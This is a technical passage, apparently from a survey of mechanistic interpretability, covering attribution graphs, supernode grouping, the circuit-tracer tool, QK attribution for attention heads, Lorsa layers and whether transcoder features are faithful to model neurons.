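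The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. They look for similar activating text, promoted tokens or edges, depending on which similarity matters for their claim. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they grouped several features related to Jordan with one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

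The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average, over the features in the target group, of each feature's total input from the source group. Features that take more of their input from outside their own group get more weight. The edges in a simplified diagram therefore depend on the grouping as well as the model, so two careful researchers could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

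Grouping is also slow. According to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries.

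They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67 per cent for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method because it uses feature descriptions, which the method also uses to form its groups. When the language model had to pick out texts that activate a group's features, both kinds of group scored about 82 per cent. The automatic method also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

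*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a fully automatic tracing system, groups neurons by their roles instead. It calculates how much each prompt token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output, then clusters neurons with similar profiles. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that nobody had defined what makes a good supernode, so they chose their own criteria: members should have similar roles and should not have opposite effects on the output, and no group should dominate. They still set the number of groups by hand.

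On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues' groups almost never mixed neurons with opposite effects, but the groups were not clearly separate. Their silhouette score, which is close to 1 for distinct groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. By this measure, the neurons don't fall into natural groups, so any boundary between supernodes is partly a matter of choice. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo instead group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

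### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group as their main worked example. The 18-layer research model completed "(N" with "DAG". Its tokenizer represents capitals with a special Caps Lock token, so the three letters form a single token, "dag". One attribution graph can therefore explain the whole completion, and the model has to combine the three initials before it produces any of them.

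The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital" activate features that promote D as the first letter, and features for "Analytics" activate one that promotes A as the second. These letter features feed into features for "DA" followed by any letter. Features for "Group" promote the final G in the same way, and all three paths lead to features that promote "DAG". The word features are active at the positions of their words, while the letter features are active at the end of the prompt, so the edges between them run through the OV circuits of attention heads.

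Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which passes through attention heads without using any other feature. Two other groups of features raise the logit for "DAG". One is active inside acronyms, and the other responds to an N at the start of an acronym. When the researchers suppressed the features for each word in the original model, the features for its initial also weakened, as expected from the graph.

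"National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph, which looks odd because the model must take into account that the N already stands for "National" and continue from "Digital". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed. If they are right, the graph omits part of the explanation and no error node shows the omission, so even a graph with very few errors could lack a step like this.

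Ameisen and colleagues also often omit necessary but uninteresting features from their published diagrams, such as those that identify an addition prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain.

### Building a graph with circuit-tracer

Researchers can do all these steps on open models with the *circuit-tracer* library. Anthropic announced the library's release in May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can build and share graphs without writing code. Lindsey and colleagues report that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

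The user loads a model with its transcoders and enters a prompt. Unlike ACDC, *circuit-tracer* needs no dataset, corrupted prompts or metric. It computes the edges, prunes the graph and opens it in a browser. Clicking a feature shows its strongest inputs and outputs, the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. The user can pin the important nodes in a separate pane, label them and combine them into supernodes. To test the resulting explanation, the user sets chosen features to new values and runs the model again.

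By default, the *circuit-tracer* package uses the pruning thresholds described above and limits each graph to 7,500 feature nodes. With the same limit, Hanna and Ameisen built each graph in seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Memory is a tighter constraint, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library loads most of their weights from disk only when they are needed, so a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory can handle Gemma 2 2B.

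### Tracing something other than a word

The same algorithm can start from inputs other than text. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3 4B, which converts each picture into 256 image tokens, and added these tokens to the graph alongside the words. Image tokens contain no text, so the researchers used maps of the image encoder's attention to work out which parts of the picture a feature responds to.

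In *circuit-tracer*, researchers can also set the target to the difference between two logits, which is useful when many features raise both. Hanna and Ameisen studied why Qwen 3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contained features for the planned word, "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". But only a small share of the influence passed through the "accountant" features, probably because most of it came from features that signal the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. Tracing the logit of "an" minus that of "a" would remove any direct effect that is equal for both.

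Some behaviour has no single revealing token. In these cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an action, such as refusing a request. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) do something similar with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed direction. They replace the output token's vector with this direction and leave the rest of the method unchanged. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark, after which the model may predict the word "removed". A graph for that word explains the harmless continuation but not how the model recognised the toxic language.

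They built two graphs for each prompt on Gemma 2 2B, one for a probe's score and one for the predicted token. Ablating the features found only in the toxicity graphs cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Ablating the features found only in the token graphs changed the prediction every time and barely affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the predictions. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same ablation had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

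The choice of direction matters too, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. A graph traced from a toxicity probe explains why the probe's score is high, but researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether that signal affects the model's output.

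## Explaining where attention looks

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as constants. This matters little when the computation of interest happens in the MLP layers, but on many prompts the task is mostly choosing where to attend. Anthropic's March 2025 graphs failed on two such prompts. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) revisited both in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a method that explains attention patterns.

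The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why the attention heads attended to that token rather than the others. Researchers already had a good idea of the answer from much smaller models, which contain induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Here that means matching the second "Aunt" to the first, a step the graph leaves out.

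The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers B, and the graph traces this answer to features for the letter B on the label of option B. If the model had wrongly chosen C, the graph could have had the same shape, so it doesn't show how the model selected the correct option.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

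A head's QK circuit gives each pair of positions a score, and softmax turns these scores into the attention pattern. The score is:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. The score is linear in each stream if the other stays fixed. If both streams are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, with one from each side. Kamath and colleagues obtain these sums from sparse autoencoders, which they train on the residual stream at every layer:

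x_q = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b + e_q

x_k = Σ aⱼfⱼ + b + e_k

Each feature has an activation a and a vector f, b is the autoencoder's constant bias, and e is the part of the stream that the autoencoder misses. Multiplying everything out gives:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(fᵢᵀWfⱼ) + Σᵢ aᵢfᵢᵀW(b + e_k) + Σⱼ aⱼ(b + e_q)ᵀWfⱼ + (b + e_q)ᵀW(b + e_k)

The first sum covers pairs of features. The next two sums combine a feature on one side with the bias or error on the other, and the last term involves no features. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can sort them by size and examine the largest.

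Some invented numbers for the Aunt Sally prompt show how this works. Suppose that the second "Aunt" has one active query feature, which signals that an aunt's or uncle's name should come next, with an activation of 2. The "Sally" token has a key feature for names of aunts and uncles, with an activation of 3, and one for first names in general, with an activation of 4. If fᵢᵀWfⱼ is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 and 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8. With made-up values for the bias and error terms, the full score is 5.0:

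| | Key: aunt's or uncle's name | Key: any first name | Key: bias and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: expects an aunt's or uncle's name | 3.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Query: bias and error | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Whether 5.0 is a high score depends on the other tokens' scores. If the next-highest token scores 2.0, "Sally" gets about 20 times as much attention, because softmax turns a difference of 3 into a ratio of e³. Removing the aunt-name feature from the key side lowers the score for "Sally" from 5.0 to 1.7, so the other token then gets slightly more attention.

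The number of terms grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features on each side, plus a bias and an error, one head has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for a single pair of positions. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have more than 300 million terms in total. Researchers therefore need to know which heads matter before they look at individual terms.

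### Dividing an edge among the heads

Finding those heads is hard in a transcoder graph because each edge sums every route from one feature to another, including routes through several heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer, so five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, not counting the different positions the signal could visit.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can still use several heads in parallel, but never a chain of them. The part of the edge that attention carries is:

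Σₕ aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) × attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

The source feature s has activation aₛ and vector vₛ, and the target feature t has activation aₜ and vector vₜ. OₕVₕ is the OV circuit of head h, and the last factor is the head's attention weight from the target's position pₜ to the source's position pₛ. Each term of the sum is a head loading, which is one head's contribution to the edge. If three heads contribute 1.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the first accounts for three quarters of the total, so its QK attributions are the ones to read first.

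This design loses some of the benefit of transcoders, because edges through an MLP layer have to pass through its neurons again. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that give each attention layer its own features. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs, so the team accepted less reliable edges through the MLPs instead.

### Aunt Sally and 1945 again

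On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to it both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The second of these depends on an earlier step, in which other heads attend from the first "Sally" back to "Aunt" and mark the name as one that follows "Aunt". These earlier heads attend to "Aunt" because query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

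To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and suppressed the aunt-name features on "Sally" only where those heads read their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

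On the World War II question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. This response comes partly from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. Features that signal a multiple-choice question strengthen the response. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to one of the wrong options.

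The improved graph shows that the model attended to option B because it had marked that option as correct, but still gives only partial evidence of how the model identified the right year. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the words "end of World War II" in the question, but error nodes obscure how that information moves between the tokens.

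Sometimes a model's answer depends on which attention heads carry the information. For example, the model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" feed into the features that represent whether the statement is correct, so the difference shows up in the head loadings rather than the nodes. One set of heads carries the edge between these features when the colour matches the fruit, and a different set carries it when the colour is wrong. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. A graph that adds up all the heads would have hidden this mechanism, even if the reader knew which tokens each head attended to.

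### Wrong answers after a harmful request

A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the same tools to explain a failure that nobody had traced before. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user planned to do harm with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

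That is about what guessing would give, so the harmful context seems to have disrupted the choice more than it made the model reliably pick the wrong option. The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the model lost track of which answer was true, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93 per cent of cases. The second was that the attention heads selected the right option and a later layer switched it, but the heads often attended more to the wrong option.

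The third explanation was interference with attention itself. The query-side feature that stood out responds to text where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It barely interacts with the "correct answer" features, but it combines with key-side features that detect harmful phrases to lower the attention score. In one of the heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs.

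Suppressing this single feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads also restored accuracy. The second result is stronger evidence that the feature acts through attention, because the narrower change doesn't directly alter the feature's other routes.

The results on the key side are less clear. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently help, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm through several features spread across many layers, so suppressing one isn't enough. Error terms also interact with the query feature in ways the researchers have not worked out. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all the questions correctly despite the harmful context, but the study doesn't establish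 where the mechanism came from.

The heads in these studies do more than help answer multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of them on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. QK attributions can also suggest too broad a rule. Another head attends from the last three digits of a year to its first digit, and its feature pairs seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

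### Replacing the attention layers

QK attribution works on the model's own heads, which may be the wrong units. A head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for it in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each learned attention feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also tried to train a wide, readable substitute for a whole attention layer, but ran into training problems they could not solve.

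He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, did get such a substitute to work. Their Lorsa layers (short for low-rank sparse attention) do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Lorsa layer replaces 32 heads with about 32,000 much simpler ones, of which only 128 are active at each token. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, so its output at position i is a fixed vector multiplied by one number:

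zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, and vⱼ is the number that the head reads at position j. Each term Aᵢⱼvⱼ in the sum therefore shows how much the earlier token at position j contributed. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads.

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

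OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has combined Lorsa layers with transcoders into what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users can build graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* hosts the replacement model's dictionary, which has about 16,000 Lorsa heads in each layer, with 64 active per token.

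These graphs show each Lorsa head as a separate triangular node. On the Dallas prompt, readers can see which heads moved information to the end of the sentence, rather than seeing one edge that combines every route. Selecting a head shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, separately and in pairs.

These additions are only as good as the reconstruction, and Lin and colleagues give no error figures for the Qwen model. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports figures for the same combination of layers in a chess model. The average error was below 30 per cent of the size of the original output in every layer, and the replacement layers explained more than 60 per cent of the variance. The second figure is more informative because it counts only what varies between inputs, while the first compares the error with the whole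 output, including any part that is the same on every input. Lorsa explained the least variance in the middle layers. Results from a chess model can't settle how well the method works on language, but these figures suggest that the reconstruction could have substantial gaps.

Lorsa also shares a weakness with transcoders. It is trained to match the output of an attention layer, not to attend to the same tokens, and He and colleagues found that its QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attended to "Dallas" is therefore a hypothesis about the original model's heads. QK attribution doesn't have this problem, because it divides up attention scores that the original model computed.

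### Retraining the model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, simplify the model instead of the explanation. In each attention head, they add a gate to every connection between two tokens, and the gate can close that connection completely. They then train the model further to minimise the number of open gates while keeping its prediction loss at or below a set target. In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of the connections stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed open, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25.

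They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, built ten pruned graphs, and measured how many attention components were needed to account for 90 per cent of an edge. On average, this took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero, they could skip most pairs, which reduced the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

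For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small"; in the original model, it took more than forty heads. The keys of these five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the work of Kamath and colleagues, who traced a similar French prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found heads that respond to "opposite" features.

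But this procedure changes the weights, so the simpler circuit belongs to the retrained model. The two versions have similar loss, so they predict text about equally well, but they may do it differently, because the training pushes the model to reorganise how it moves information. The sparse version therefore can't explain why the original model gave a particular answer. A developer could deploy the sparse version and trace that instead, but the attribution-graph results come only from GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B required too much compute.

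### Tracing attention without trained dictionaries

Two methods from 2026 work on the unmodified model without autoencoders or transcoders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use singular value decomposition to break each head's QK matrix into pairs of query and key directions. They then split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers, and measure how much each output contributes along each direction. To select the contributions that matter, they remove them in order of importance until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the earlier heads produces a circuit for the prompt.

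On the Mary and John task in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits had 87 nodes and 215 edges on average, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the method's predecessor. But many of the connections are hard to interpret. An automatic test found a description that fitted better than chance for 63 per cent of connections in GPT-2 small and only 31 per cent in Gemma. The method also treats each MLP layer as a single component, so it can show that an MLP influenced attention but not what the MLP computed.

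Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher chooses, such as the category of an item in a list. They collect query-key pairs that match on the feature and pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the average products of queries and keys in the two sets reveals the directions that the head uses for that feature. The method directly measures how much of an attention score the chosen features explain, but it can't find features that the researcher didn't think to look for. In tests on small artificial models, it also failed to recover the features' correct dimensions when a head had too few dimensions to keep the features apart.

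Franco and colleagues' method suits a researcher who has a prompt but no hypothesis, while Lee and colleagues' method is better for testing a specific idea about an attention head. Neither replaces a feature graph, because they don't trace computation through the MLP layers.

### Effects that remain untraced

Most attribution graphs still leave attention unexplained, including those that Hanna and Ameisen and Palit and colleagues published in 2026.

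QK attribution explains each attention score separately, which makes competition between tokens hard to trace. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The harm study found such an effect because the researchers had a specific failure to explain and compared the two options by hand. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find these effects. Franco and colleagues measure attention after the softmax, so their method accounts for competing tokens, but many of the signals it finds have no clear description.

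Token position is another gap in these explanations. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the tokens' positions, so part of the attention score comes from information that is not in the residual stream and has no feature. For example, if a text mentions two aunts, the model may need to attend more to the more recent one. Kamath and colleagues left that case for later work. Franco and colleagues include the rotation in their calculation, which gives the correct score but doesn't by itself separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of its content.

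## Whether the nodes belong to the model

Most nodes in an attribution graph are transcoder features, and the original model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. A transcoder can accurately reproduce an MLP layer's outputs through steps the layer doesn't use, in which case it lacks mechanistic faithfulness.

Features can be readable without belonging to the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions under standard statistical analysis.

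### A feature that the original layer lacks

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives perhaps the simplest example. The original is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons easily. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

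p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature activates on p and outputs p. The original layer processes p as three separate numbers and has no unit for the combination. In the transcoder, the features for those three numbers shifted so that they no longer activate on p. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Whether the extra feature forms depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Ordinary text is full of stock phrases and boilerplate, so transcoders for language models could easily meet the same conditions.

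For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature's activation drops to 0.5, so on its own it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder gives the correct output on p, but its outputs don't depend on the inputs in the same way as the original layer's.

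Olah notes that this kind of error has limits. A per-layer transcoder has to match the model's state after every MLP layer, and two sorting algorithms that had to match their memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features write to many layers, are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The CLT replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits while still matching the model's behaviour. This could also explain the missing reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features in the earlier CLT graph.

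### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the original layer's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal for the first three numbers and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature fills the whole three-by-three block with ones. Training can penalise the difference:

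‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both matrices in full would take an enormous amount of compute for a large model, so Olah multiplies each by random vectors and compares the results. This gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, and needs little extra computation. Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature from the toy transcoder, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated.

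Olah presents this as a preliminary result and names two difficulties. A transcoder can artificially improve the match by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change its slopes but contribute nothing useful. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, and each of those neurons also helps to represent other things, the Jacobian contains small terms that come only from this sharing, and a good transcoder should leave them out.

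### Neurons inside the dictionary

The transcoder's features can be compared with the toy layer's known neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the same comparison on 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the learned features were near-copies of single neurons.

Neurons in these models are gated, so each multiplies two readings of its input x:

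a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

When such a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate if a is positive, or w_up − w_gate if a is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match the input and output directions of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster.

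The table gives their results for the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, each with about 262,000 features per layer.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of features, two thirds of the way up | Share of activations, two thirds of the way up | Share of activations, average over later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

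Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. The rise from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent was measured in a single layer of each model, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. The averages in the last column use a threshold of 0.7. They range from 14 to 59 per cent across all 13 transcoders and do not rise steadily with model size. The share of features grows because the larger models have more neurons while the dictionaries stay the same size.

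The same pattern appears in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where the share was about 38 per cent. In the first third, they never exceeded 33 per cent. A typical graph therefore mixes nodes that have a clear counterpart in the model with nodes whose status is uncertain, and the latter are most common in the early layers.

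### Slopes and random seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested the transcoders by computing the cosine similarity between each MLP layer's Jacobian and its transcoder's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Features that each combined several neurons could also have matched the Jacobian when added together, so the test does not inherently favour features that copy neurons. In late layers, an equally small set of the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

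This test covers only very small changes to the input, but an experiment on arithmetic used larger ones. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them cut accuracy from about 94 per cent to 23.6 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of which closely matched the neurons' output directions. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the original layer's output lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent. Subtracting only the 63 lowered it to 75.2 per cent, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

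They conclude that the 24 loosely matched features are artefacts of incomplete training. Their own figures make that doubtful, because removing the 24 along with the 63 did far more damage than removing the 63 alone. The 24 seem to contribute a part of the sum that matters only when the rest is removed.

Another test is to retrain the transcoder from a different random seed, which changes only its starting weights. A feature that reflects something in the model should recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a closely matching encoder and decoder. For transcoders that keep exactly 64 features active on each token, about 20,000 of 256,000 features recurred, and 62 per cent of those were neuron features. Expanding the transcoders to a million features raised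 the count to only 22,000. Both counts are close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted once for each sign.

Transcoders with the JumpReLU threshold gave a different result. About 67,000 of their features recurred, but the dictionary contained only about 13,000 neuron features. More than 50,000 stable features match no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. Their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong for these dictionaries. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses JumpReLU, so this exception may matter for production models.

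A feature that recurs across seeds isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Olah's memorising feature arises from the training data and the sparsity penalty, which stay the same when the seed changes, so it would probably recur too.

A transcoder's random starting weights can also affect its final features. In the transcoders with a fixed number of active features, features that didn't match neurons kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to zero, so the random start may account for much of what a researcher sees in these features. In the JumpReLU version, most of the features that ever activate had moved well away from their starting directions.

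When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Training reached the same loss faster. Researchers therefore can't use reconstruction error to choose between these two very different dictionaries.

### Pruned neurons as a stand-in

If so many useful features are neurons, researchers could skip the transcoder and use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this pruning worked badly on its own. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. Measured by KL divergence, the corrected model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders. The pattern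 held across the models they tested.

The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much better. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what a transcoder learns improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because they trained the linear maps partly to lower the KL divergence, while the transcoders had no such tuning. In the joint review, further training the GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions also lowered their KL divergence, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training.

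An attribution graph can use neurons as its nodes instead of features. Anything missing from the graph is then a set of real neurons that the researcher left out and could put back, rather than an error vector with no known structure. However, a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so the edges into it are approximations, whereas edges into a transcoder feature are exact within the local replacement model.

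At the same number of nodes, neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Gemma Scope transcoders, in the practical range of 10 to 100 active features per token. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output runs through nodes rather than errors. Transcoders with a fixed number of active features did not score higher than the neurons.

### Concepts without a neuron

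The strongest evidence for learned features comes from two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common ones, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best detected each one. The text that activated that unit most contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

A standard accuracy test would have missed this, because the chosen neurons could still separate texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly. They were active on the phrase but more active on something else. The score also depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder scored 21.7 per cent and a plainer type scored 2.6 per cent.

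Learned features can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents each such concept as a unit, but they think transcoders may have an advantage for early layers and very specific concepts.

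### The 2026 return to neurons

Several other groups argued in 2026 that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that Arora and colleagues' compact neuron circuits depend on a suitable attribution method.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the interpretability company Goodfire. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts the router chose, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have one role that accounts for nearly all their effect.

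AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron to test whether people could describe these roles. Given only the description, a language model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The non-activating passages were random text, which is easier to reject than a near miss. A stricter test removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have repaired.

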